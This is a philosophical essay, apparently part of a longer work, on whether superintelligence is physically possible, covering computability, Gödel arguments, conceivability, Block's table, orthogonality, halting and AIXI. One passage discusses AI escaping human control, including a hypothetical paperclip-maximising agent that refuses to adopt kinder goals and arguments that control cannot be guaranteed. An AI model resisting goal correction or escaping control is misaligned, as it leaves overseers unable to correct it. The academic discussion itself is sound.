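In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains why this does not settle whether a computer could reproduce the work of a brain, though many writers have thought it does. The thesis concerns what people can calculate by rote, and Turing did not present it as a limit on what brains or other physical systems can do.

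The philosopher John Searle wrote that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the brain. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) criticises such inferences, which he calls the "Church–Turing fallacy", following Jack Copeland. The thesis applies to the brain only if what the brain does is computable in the relevant sense, which someone has to show first.

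The argument for machine intelligence therefore needs a separate, physical thesis. Deutsch proposed one in 1985, when he conjectured that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that can be fully stated. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every classical system, because the possible states of a classical system form a continuum and there are not enough finite inputs to describe them all. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer able to simulate every finite physical system is compatible with what we know about the interactions in nature. His later version of the principle is that a computer able to simulate any physical system is itself physically possible. This principle would be false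 in the worm world. It is a conjecture about our own laws of nature, and physicalists can reject it.

The argument needs less than perfect simulation. The *Church-Turing Thesis* entry formulates a weaker claim, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, named after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, and whether it is true is an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that an ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting state into behaviour that no Turing machine could reproduce, but nobody knows whether such a starting state could physically occur. István Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that would use gravity's slowing of time to calculate things no Turing machine can. Physical randomness, if it exists, may be another exception,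 because a Turing machine is deterministic.

None of these cases gives much reason to doubt that a computer could simulate a brain. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neural mechanisms can use the exotic spacetimes that such machines would rely on. If brains use random noise, engineers can give a computer a source of noise too. Brains also keep working through small changes in temperature and chemistry, which suggests that a simulation need not be perfectly precise.

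Piccinini warns that even a true thesis about all physical systems would not show that the brain is a computer, because it would apply equally to the weather. This matters to psychologists who want to explain thinking as computation, but it matters less here, because a simulation of someone proving a theorem produces a real proof. However, the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis doesn't limit how long a simulation may take, and a machine that needs a century to simulate one second of thought would be too slow to be useful.

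### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that no computer could do everything a human mind does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces the best-known argument to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed operations corresponds to a formal system S, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel had shown that for any such system with enough arithmetic in it, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not provable in S". If S proved the sentence, it would prove something false. So if S is sound, the sentence is unprovable in S and therefore true. Lucas argued that the machine can never produce this sentence, but we can see that it is true. Adding the sentence to the axioms only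 creates a different machine, which has its own unprovable sentence.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that we can know S is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the machine can also prove the conditional "if S is consistent, then the sentence is true". To do better than the machine, we would have to see that S is consistent. If S captured the reasoning of an entire human brain, it would probably be far too complicated for us to tell. Lucas replied to a related objection, that people may be inconsistent, by saying that we treat our contradictions as mistakes and correct them. This is a reasonable description of how people think, but it doesn't show that we could check the consistency of a system as complex as the brain.

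The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), also contains a cleverer form of it. Suppose a formal system F captures my reasoning, and I know this. I know I am sound, so I know F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with the added statement "I am F". So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But given my supposition, I am equivalent to F′, which cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes that F cannot have captured my reasoning.

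Chalmers took this version seriously, and found the fault in the innocent-looking assumption that I know I am sound. He showed that it leads to a contradiction even if nothing about the thinker is computable. Write B(A) for "I believe A", and let the thinker construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the thinker does not believe it:

G ⇔ ¬B(G)

A thinker who believed G would also believe ¬B(G), by the definition of G, and B(G), by noticing its own belief. These contradict each other, so the thinker can work out that B(G) → B(false). If it is certain that it believes nothing contradictory, it can infer ¬B(G), which is equivalent to G. It now believes G and knows that it does, so it has the contradictory beliefs it was certain it didn't have. Therefore, any consistent reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and keep track of its beliefs in this way cannot be certain of its own consistency,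 whether it is a computer or a soul. The logician Wesley Wrigley also rejects Penrose's conclusion in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, arguing that the theorems do not imply that the mind is non-computational.

### A physical brain that no computer can simulate

Even if Penrose's argument fails, his view shows that someone can think the brain is physical and still deny that a computer could do its work. Penrose (1990) holds that mental states depend on the same physical laws that govern inanimate objects, but he thinks conscious thought uses a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (Penrose 1996), he looks for this process in whatever happens when a quantum system gives a definite result on measurement, and suggests that protein tubes inside neurons might use it. He illustrates the general idea with a toy universe that evolves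 according to whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. No algorithm can determine this for every equation, so no computer could calculate the toy universe's future, even though that future would be completely fixed.

Whether Penrose is a physicalist is disputable. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls him a dualist in one sense, because he believes in a mental world that is grounded in the physical world but separate from it. The example holds either way, because the definition of physicalism doesn't require physical processes to be computable, so a physicalist could accept Penrose's account of the brain without contradiction.

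Penrose's account would not make artificial intelligence impossible either. He says that a properly intelligent device would have to harness the same non-computable physics, which we do not yet understand well enough to build one, even in principle. Chalmers replies that his argument for superintelligence, which starts from the possibility of emulating a brain, does not require the AI to be a computer. If brains rely on special quantum processes, artificial systems might rely on them too. This reply works against Penrose, who rejects the premise about computers but does not object to other materials, though it would not work against someone who concluded from Lucas's argument that the mind is no kind of mechanism. That conclusion is unsupported, because the argument from Gödel's theorem is unsound. Without that argument, as Chalmers noted in 1995, there is little reason to believe that the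 physics of the brain is non-computable.

### Dreyfus, Searle and Block

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that a computer could not emulate human thought, because the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanical system that relies on "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units, and that engineers could build such systems. Today's language models are networks of this kind. They run on digital computers, which follow rules, but those rules govern the network's arithmetic and are not rules for thinking about a subject. Dreyfus may therefore have been right about the programs of his time without having found a limit on machines in general.

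Searle's objection is different, since he accepted that a computer could simulate the brain. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room, carrying out by hand a program that answers questions about simple stories. By following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, he would give the right answers in Chinese without understanding the stories. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Penrose found this quite persuasive for simple programs, but not conclusive for the far more complicated ones that might match a brain. He added that if an algorithm did have some awareness, the person carrying it out would not necessarily share it.

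Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaving like an intelligent being does not guarantee having the right inner states, since a machine could look up every reply in an enormous table. Chalmers disagrees with Searle and Block about how much a simulation would lack. He thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as ours would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his case for superintelligence does not depend on this. He stipulates that he is measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

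The stipulation fits the definition of a capability by its results, but it leaves open whether such a system would understand anything or could suffer. It also does not rebut Penrose's view that mere computation could not properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness.

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers distinguishes three questions that people often confuse when arguing about computers and minds: what it takes to simulate our physical actions, what it takes to produce conscious awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. For each, one might think that computation is enough, that physics is enough but computation is not, or that even physics is not enough. Only the views about simulating our actions matter for the principle. Searle and Penrose both deny that computation alone produces consciousness, but they disagree about whether a computer could simulate our actions.

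### Dualists can accept the conclusion

The same distinction explains why physicalism is not necessary. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, yet he defends the argument for superintelligence. These positions are compatible because a dualist can accept that physical processes are enough to produce our behaviour. The zombie argument, which Chalmers has used to support dualism, starts from imagined beings that behave exactly as we do but are not conscious.

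A dualist who thinks consciousness affects behaviour can also accept the conclusion, provided a machine could reproduce those effects or engineers could create the non-physical process itself. Dualism blocks the argument only if the non-physical part of the mind affects what we can do and nothing artificial could have the same effect. Chalmers sees little evidence for dualism this strong, and thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical. But because we know so little about the brain and consciousness, he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

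## Does a coherent description show that the thing described is possible?

Someone might think that coherence establishes the principle even if physicalism does not. Philosophers often argue that something is possible because we can conceive of it, and people argue the same way when they call superintelligence possible because they can describe it without contradiction. David Hume stated the rule in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739): "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". We can imagine a golden mountain, so one could exist, but we cannot imagine a mountain without a valley, so we regard that as impossible.

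Hume's rule fails for physical possibility. We can imagine a spacecraft that travels faster than light, but the laws of physics forbid it. Philosophers who defend versions of the rule today therefore conclude only that what we conceive is metaphysically possible, perhaps under different laws. Even if they are right, a coherent description of a superintelligence would not show that our laws of physics allow one.

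### Water without hydrogen

Kripke's work suggests that the rule can fail for metaphysical possibility too. "Water contains no hydrogen" is not a contradiction, and people who knew no chemistry could have believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) explains how Kripke combined two kinds of knowledge in such cases. We know by philosophical reflection that if water is H2O, it is necessarily H2O, because a liquid with another composition would be another substance, and we know from chemistry that water is H2O. So water could not have lacked hydrogen, although nobody could have discovered this by reflection alone.

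Chalmers replies that people who imagine water without hydrogen have imagined something possible and misdescribed it. The clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes could have been some other compound. If Kripke is right, a world with that compound in its rivers contains no water, but is still possible.

Kripke's examples therefore matter less for capabilities than for substances. The mistake comes from using a name, such as "water", for something whose nature we may not know. We describe a capability by its results, so it has no hidden composition. Similarly, if we describe a liquid only as something that quenches thirst and fills lakes, it can be made of anything that does both. The examples would matter more to someone who used "intelligence" as a name for whatever goes on in human brains. In that sense of the word, a computer that outperformed us at everything might not be intelligent,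 but it would still have the capabilities.

### Ideal reflection

Ignorance can also make impossible things seem conceivable. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is a whole number greater than 2. Until Andrew Wiles proved this in 1994, anyone could have said that they saw no contradiction in the idea of a counterexample, but his proof shows that a counterexample was always impossible.

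The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that I can conceive of something if I can imagine a world that I take to make it true, and that merely failing to rule it out is not enough. Someone who tried to imagine Fermat's Last Theorem being false would probably have pictured mathematicians announcing a counterexample, but mathematicians can make mistakes, so the theorem could still be true in the world they pictured. Yablo compares conceiving to seeing, because both can mislead us but still give us some reason to believe what they present, unless we have grounds for doubt. He concedes that we understand errors of perception much better than errors about what is possible.

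Chalmers wants a link between conceivability and possibility that never fails, so he sets a higher standard. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* he calls a hypothesis prima facie conceivable for people who cannot rule it out by reasoning when they first consider it, and ideally conceivable if even ideal reflection could not rule it out. A paradox that the philosopher José Benardete published in 1964 illustrates the difference. Suppose you are alive at noon and infinitely many grim reapers are waiting. One will kill you at 1 pm if you are still alive then, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on, with no first reaper. Nothing else can kill you.

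The description contradicts itself, even though no single part of it does. Each reaper seems conceivable, and the whole arrangement does too at first. But you cannot be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have struck, and no reaper can have killed you, because you would first have had to survive all the earlier ones.

Chalmers holds that a situation is metaphysically possible if we can coherently imagine it and no further reasoning would reveal a flaw in what we imagined. Critics accept that this may be true of an ideal reasoner but question whether human beings ever meet that standard. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only much better performance at things people already do, so it probably contains no hidden contradiction. More ambitious descriptions might contain one. For example, a program that could tell whether any given program will ever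 stop sounds coherent, but Turing's work implies that no such program can exist.

### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts that we can judge possibilities far from everyday life. He thinks we know that a table could have stood two feet to the left and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists other knowledge he allows, such as inferring that trees are possible from their existence. But he denies that we can know, by our own powers, whether there could be a three-inch sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light, or a perfect being. Some arguments for the existence of God start from the possibility of a perfect being.

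Van Inwagen applies Yablo's test strictly. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism* quotes the passage in which he describes an attempt to imagine transparent iron. We might picture a physicist accepting a Nobel Prize for discovering it and showing the crowd something that looks like a piece of glass. According to van Inwagen, the world we have then imagined does not contain transparent iron. To imagine one that does, we would have to imagine the metal's structure in the kind of detail physicists need to explain superconductivity.

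Many descriptions of superintelligence resemble van Inwagen's Nobel ceremony. We picture a machine announcing a cure for cancer without picturing how it found the cure. Pinker made a similar complaint with his comparison to Superman. Aaronson's emulated Einstein does better by this standard. Aaronson did not describe the process behind the theories in the detail van Inwagen wanted, but he didn't need to invent it, since it had already taken place in Einstein's head.

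Van Inwagen allows philosophers slightly more freedom than physicists. The Finnish paper *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa* quotes his suggestion that someone imagining transparent iron might let Planck's constant vary. This could help to show that transparent iron is metaphysically possible, but not that our physics allows it, because Planck's constant has a fixed value in our physics.

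Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument depends on the view that we learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds, and that it is far from obvious that any such worlds exist. They still defend a weaker claim, which they think is enough to support his advice about method. That advice seems sound here, because if we cannot tell by imagination whether iron could be transparent, we should not expect to learn by imagination alone whether matter could think far better than we do.

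### The zombie argument

The best-known modern argument from conceivability is directed against physicalism itself. A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is physically exactly like one of us and behaves in the same way, but has no conscious experience. Let P be the complete physical truth about our world, and let Q be a truth about consciousness, for example that someone is in pain. The argument then runs:

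1. We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The definition of physicalism implies that it is false if zombies are possible, because a zombie world would be a minimal physical duplicate of ours that lacked consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* illustrates this with a metaphor of Kripke's, in which God creates the whole physical universe. If God had to do anything further to produce consciousness, physicalism is false.

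Physicalists cannot rebut the zombie argument by saying that the laws of nature rule out zombies, because dualists can agree. A dualist may think that brains like ours always come with experiences under the actual laws, but that the laws could have been different. So even people who accept the argument usually think that zombies are physically impossible, though conceivable and metaphysically possible. That view contradicts the principle that whatever we can conceive is physically realisable.

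Some physicalists deny that we can conceive of zombies. Daniel Dennett argued that people who think they can do so underestimate the task. In his view, consciousness is a large collection of capacities for handling information, and a zombie by definition has all of them.

Many other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin compare the case with water and H2O. If pain is a certain brain state, nothing could be in that state without being in pain, even though we can think of one without the other. Brian Loar explains why the two seem distinct by saying that we have two very different concepts of a single property. We recognise pain by having it, but we think of the brain state through a theory.

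A parallel argument favours physicalism. Keith Frankish described "anti-zombies", physical duplicates of us whose physical nature alone makes them conscious. They seem conceivable too. But zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because they are physically identical, so if physical facts alone make one conscious, they make the other conscious too. One natural conclusion is that conceivability does not show possibility. Chalmers's best reply seems to be that anti-zombies are not really conceivable.

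Similarly, "our physical laws allow a superintelligence" and "our physical laws forbid every superintelligence" both appear coherent, but only one is true. The world of worms showed that a law could limit intelligence. Because both claims are coherent, we have to examine our own laws to find out whether they impose such a limit.

### What a physicalist could say instead

A physicalist might tell Chalmers that conceiving of zombies does not show that they are possible, and then tell Pinker that superintelligence is possible because we can conceive of it. These replies are consistent only if the two cases differ in some relevant way.

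The difference might lie in the concepts. Hill and McLaughlin suggest that we imagine experiences and physical things using different mental faculties, so the two are unusually easy to separate in thought. This doesn't happen when we think about a machine that proves theorems, since the machine and its output are both public and physical. A physicalist could therefore reasonably trust conceivability about capabilities and distrust it about consciousness, but this would establish only that the capability is metaphysically possible.

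A more useful account relies on precedent. We know reasoning is possible because human reasoners exist, so we don't have to rely on imagination. We have no such precedent for zombies, since no one has ever identified one. Most of us also extend what we know to similar cases. *Modal epistemology made concrete* recommends reasoning by analogy when we cannot fill in every detail of an imagined situation. A brain that worked somewhat faster than ours would be closely analogous to ones we know. The analogy is much weaker for a mind that surpassed ours as far as ours surpass those of mice.

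To reason about unfamiliar cases, we need to know how familiar ones work. In Williamson's everyday example, a rock slides down a mountain and stops in a bush. We can work out that without the bush it would have ended up in the lake, because we know how rocks move on slopes. If we keep the laws of nature fixed, we can ask in the same way what would happen if a brain were larger or its signals faster. Imagination helps, but the answer depends on what we know about brains and signals.

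On this account, a physicalist can use coherence to rule out contradictory descriptions, but physics may still rule out what a consistent one describes. A physicalist can consistently say this to both Chalmers and Pinker. But then the coherence of "superintelligence" no longer supports the claim that one could exist, so all the support has to come from precedents and mechanisms.

### A lookup table larger than the universe

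The need for a mechanism is clearest in Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table. Block imagined a list of all the sensible typed conversations that could take place within some fixed time. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins exactly like the current one and types the next line.

Suppose the table has to cover conversations of 1,000 characters, roughly 170 words of English, and each character can be any of 100 symbols. The number of possible conversations is

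100^1000 = (10^2)^1000 = 10^2000

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store an entire conversation, we would need 10^1920 such universes. Our universe has only enough atoms to cover conversations of 40 characters, since 100^40 = 10^80. The question "Could you tell me the way to the museum?" uses all 40 characters, leaving none for an answer.

Most strings of symbols are gibberish, and Block's table includes only the sensible ones. That makes it far shorter, but still too long to build. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, there are about 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, reasonable conversations of 1,000 characters, which is about 10^221 for every atom in the observable universe.

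A bigger universe would not solve the problem either. To answer within an hour, the machine would have to keep its table within half a light-hour of the person typing, because no signal travels faster than light. General relativity implies that more than about 10^65 hydrogen atoms in a sphere of that size would form a black hole. The laws of physics therefore rule out the table if each atom stores one conversation.

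But people hold conversations of 1,000 characters with brains that weigh about 1.4 kilograms. Language models hold them too, using far fewer stored numbers than the table has entries. So the capability is physically possible, even though the table is not. Showing that one design cannot work is weak evidence against a capability unless the reason applies to every design.

The example also undermines the argument that a machine could produce any superintelligent behaviour by looking up its responses in a table. Any behaviour of limited length, however brilliant, is a finite set of input-output pairs, which could in theory be listed in a table. Such a table shows only that the behaviour has a consistent description and that an idealised computer with unlimited memory could produce it. We know that ordinary conversation is physically possible because people converse. To show the same for a capability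 that nobody has yet, we need a mechanism that fits inside the universe.

### A bridge across the Atlantic

In a 2019 public conversation with Chalmers, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), Dennett complained that philosophers spend too much time on "logical possibilities that are importantly negligible in every other regard". Block's table would be a good example. Dennett was talking about artificial minds, although he thought they were possible in a much stronger sense than the table is. He said that people are conscious and are "robots made of robots made of robots", so in principle someone could make a conscious being out of other materials.

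Dennett nevertheless expected that we would not see an artificial conscious agent, and compared imagined AI projects with a bridge across the Atlantic. Such a bridge is possible, but nobody will build it, even in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and would be foolish. He thought that we already have plenty of conscious agents and that artificial ones would be less wonderful. He wanted people to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

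Chalmers had opened the discussion by describing a vast space of possible minds. The minds of all the humans who have ever lived, about a hundred billion by his count, occupy only a tiny corner of it. The size of this space depends on what kind of possibility is meant. If it contains every mind that someone could consistently describe, it must be vast, but its size doesn't show how many of those minds matter could produce. Chalmers also argued that learning, artificial evolution and AI systems that design better AI systems would each take us further into the space.

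Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in this except the emphasis. They disagreed mainly about what people would choose to build, and neither thought that a proof of possibility in principle would settle that. Chalmers doubted that people would stop at tools, because armies, financial firms and scientists would all gain by letting fast systems act without waiting for a human. No one has comparable reasons to build an Atlantic bridge. Dennett replied that if such pressures did make autonomous AI inevitable, we were in for "a very bad future indeed".

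### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Arguments about the dangers of superintelligence often depend on another claim about possibility, the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, we cannot assume that a machine would be wise or kind merely because it was very intelligent.

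People often defend the thesis by describing an example and observing that it makes sense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says there is "nothing paradoxical" about an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. This appeals to coherence, so by itself it shows at most that such an AI is metaphysically possible. Bostrom's 2012 claim was suitably modest. He explained in a note that, under the thesis, almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a goal of our choosing.

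The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an intelligent system whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think the claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to consider which goals are worth pursuing, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises,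 and they argue that at least one premise is false if it keeps a single meaning.

Bostrom defines intelligence in this context as something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. This definition almost guarantees that his examples are coherent, whereas one that required an intelligent agent to have good goals would almost guarantee that the thesis is false.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that the argument for risk survives because an agent may be able to reflect on its goals without having any reason to change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips understands every book on ethics and considers adopting a kinder goal. If it judges this option by its present goal, it will predict fewer paperclips and decline. Müller and Cannon could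 answer that a truly general intelligence would not always judge new goals by its old ones, since people sometimes change what they care about most. But they would need to show that high intelligence inevitably changes an agent's goals for the better, even though many clever people have thought about morality and still behaved badly.

Bostrom had also considered the possibility that there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being. He argued that even then, a system could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in that sense. A system's ability to get results is what makes it dangerous, whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent.

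Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, offered a defence that depends less on coherence. He argued that if some goal were incompatible with high intelligence, then, for example, a human society with ample resources and a strong motivation to achieve that goal would be unable to pursue it effectively. This is hard to believe of paperclips, because factories already make them, and the people who design the machines don't have to love paperclips.

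Armstrong's argument starts from what people can already do, so it supports physical possibility better than an argument from an imagined machine does. It still does not show how likely any particular combination of abilities and goals is. Engineers train a system's abilities and goals together, and this training may make some combinations common and others very rare. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can therefore consistently expect the first superintelligence to be friendly, hostile or neither.

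## Which described capabilities do mathematics and the theory of computation rule out?

Turing's work of 1936 implies that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The task seems clear, since every program either stops or does not. A device that could do it would be very useful. For example, given a program that works through the whole numbers and stops only if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the device would report that the program runs for ever. Its owner would then know that the theorem is true without waiting for Wiles's proof.

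### The halting problem

The proof supposes that there is such a program and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input x. After a finite time it always gives the right output: "halts" if P stops when run on x, and "loops" if P runs for ever.
2. We can use H as a component of another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P halts when run on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
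3. D is itself a program, so we can run D on its own text.
4. If D halts on its own text, H outputs "halts", which makes D loop. If D loops on its own text, H outputs "loops", which makes D halt.
5. Either way we have a contradiction, so there is no such program as H.

Write P(P) for the program P run on its own text. D's construction guarantees that, for every P:

D(P) halts ⇔ P(P) does not halt

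Putting D in place of P gives the contradiction:

D(D) halts ⇔ D(D) does not halt

The proof does not depend on H's speed, size or design, so better engineering cannot overcome this limit. Even a superintelligence running on a computer could not determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The proof excludes any single method that works for all programs. Many programs still obviously stop or obviously don't, and a better mathematician or machine can settle more of the difficult cases. The proof also depends on letting programs use unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states. If it receives no outside input and has not stopped after 2^b steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself for ever. In principle, we can therefore decide halting for any real computer by running it and counting the steps. With one kilobyte of memory,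 or 8,192 bits, this could take 2^8192 steps, or about 10^2466, which is too many to run in practice.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, among others, have used the halting problem to argue that nobody could guarantee control over a superintelligence. Their argument imagines a checker that could tell, for every program, whether running it would ever harm people. For any harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, partly disagrees with the conclusion. Computer scientists often use Rice's theorem to extend the halting result to other properties of programs, but Fox finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent,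 contained or moral. In any case, engineers need assurance only about the programs they actually run, not every possible program, and they can choose ones that are easier to check.

### Machines that compute more than Turing machines

The halting proof works because D can contain H, which requires H to be a program. A physical device that does something no program can do could be described without contradiction. For example, when you type in the text of an ordinary program, the device shows a green light if the program halts and a red light if it does not. Computing what no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation, and whether anything can do it depends on the laws of physics.

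A device that decides halting for every ordinary program is not contradictory, but it would have limits. If we connected copies of it to ordinary computers, the proof that no ordinary program can decide halting for all ordinary programs would also show that the device could not decide halting for all of these improved computers. A device that decides halting for every possible device is therefore contradictory under any laws of nature.

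*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) surveys several proposals for hypercomputers. One is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. A machine that took half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and so on, would finish them all within one second.

Other proposals, such as Németi's, use exotic spacetimes from general relativity. A computer stays outside a rotating black hole while its owner falls in. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, signals from the computer's infinite future can all reach the owner within a finite time on the owner's watch. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal arrives in that time, the owner knows that the program never halts.

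The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for deciding whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no Turing machine can do for every equation. One would prepare a system with infinitely many possible states, whose lowest energy is zero exactly when the equation has such a solution. Someone who could steer the system into its lowest state and measure its energy would have the answer.

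Grabowska and Gunia argue that none of these proposals gives reason to expect a real hypercomputer. They follow the logician Martin Davis, who noticed that the proposals usually assume something infinite, such as endless memory or perfectly precise measurement. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a finite region of space can contain, seems to exclude both. Grabowska and Gunia also cite Aaronson's objection that the proposals either change the known laws of physics or rely on phenomena that may not exist in our universe.

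As Fox explains, ordinary quantum computers may solve a problem with fewer resources, but they cannot compute anything that Turing machines cannot. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Quantum computers also do not offer the almost unlimited storage that some have hoped for. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n quantum bits, even though describing their state can take 2^n numbers.

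This is good evidence against hypercomputers, but it comes from current physics, not a mathematical proof, so a new physical theory could weaken it. We would also have trouble recognising a hypercomputer if we had one. We could confirm a green light (the program halts) by running the program until it stopped, but we could not confirm every red light (the program never halts) this way, however long we ran it.

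Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum technology offers no clear path to superintelligence. They argue, in part, that a quantum computer would have to compute something uncomputable to set off an explosive growth of intelligence. They don't give a convincing reason for this requirement. As far as we know, people don't compute anything uncomputable, so a machine could greatly exceed human intelligence without doing so either.

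### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. It has an exact definition, but no computer can run it.

The agent and its environment take turns. Each time the agent acts, it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI chooses actions so as to maximise the total reward it can expect over a set period, without knowing in advance what environment it is in. The choice works as follows:

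1. Consider every program q that could be generating the environment, and keep those that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far.
2. Give each remaining program the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow each available action, assuming that later actions are also chosen in the best way.
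4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

Simpler explanations get more weight. If a light has flashed every ten seconds for an hour, a short program can produce the same flashes forever, while one that stops them at some arbitrary moment usually has to be longer.

AIXI is uncomputable because some of the programs it has to consider run for ever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify all such programs. A computer therefore cannot calculate the weights exactly.

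Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per turn. He proved that it performs at least as well, in a certain sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But each turn takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Even if l is only 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301. Unlike AIXI, AIXItl also cannot learn patterns that only longer or slower programs could generate.

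In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues made an approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next observation from a limited stretch of recent history. They also sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. The program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It lacks AIXI's generality because it cannot learn an environment that its family of models describes badly.

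AIXI itself may be less ideal than it looks. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that some choices of language make AIXI behave very badly. For example, a language could give the hypothesis that trying anything new leads to disaster so much weight that AIXI never explores.

The idea of a machine that always acts as AIXI would is coherent, but such a machine is physically impossible if hypercomputers are. In that case, it is a counterexample from the study of intelligence to the unrestricted principle. It doesn't count against the comparative principle, because a machine can be much better than people without being ideal.

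### When a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps

Many capabilities are computable but require too much computation to be practical. Suppose n switches can each be on or off, and exactly one setting of them opens a lock. If the only way to find that setting is to try them one by one, opening the lock can take 2^n attempts. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten more switches multiply the work by about a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

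The table compares this search with tasks whose running time grows more slowly. It gives the largest n that a computer could handle in a year at each of two speeds.

| Steps needed | At 10^18 steps a second | At 10^21 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 5.6 trillion | 178 trillion |
| n³ | 316 million | 3.2 billion |
| 2^n | 84 | 94 |

Running Aaronson's emulated Einstein a thousand times faster would help greatly with problems whose running time grows slowly with their size, and hardly at all with a blind search. But Einstein, as Aaronson pointed out, did not search blindly, and seeing which possibilities to ignore can help far more than speed.

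### What P ≠ NP can and cannot support

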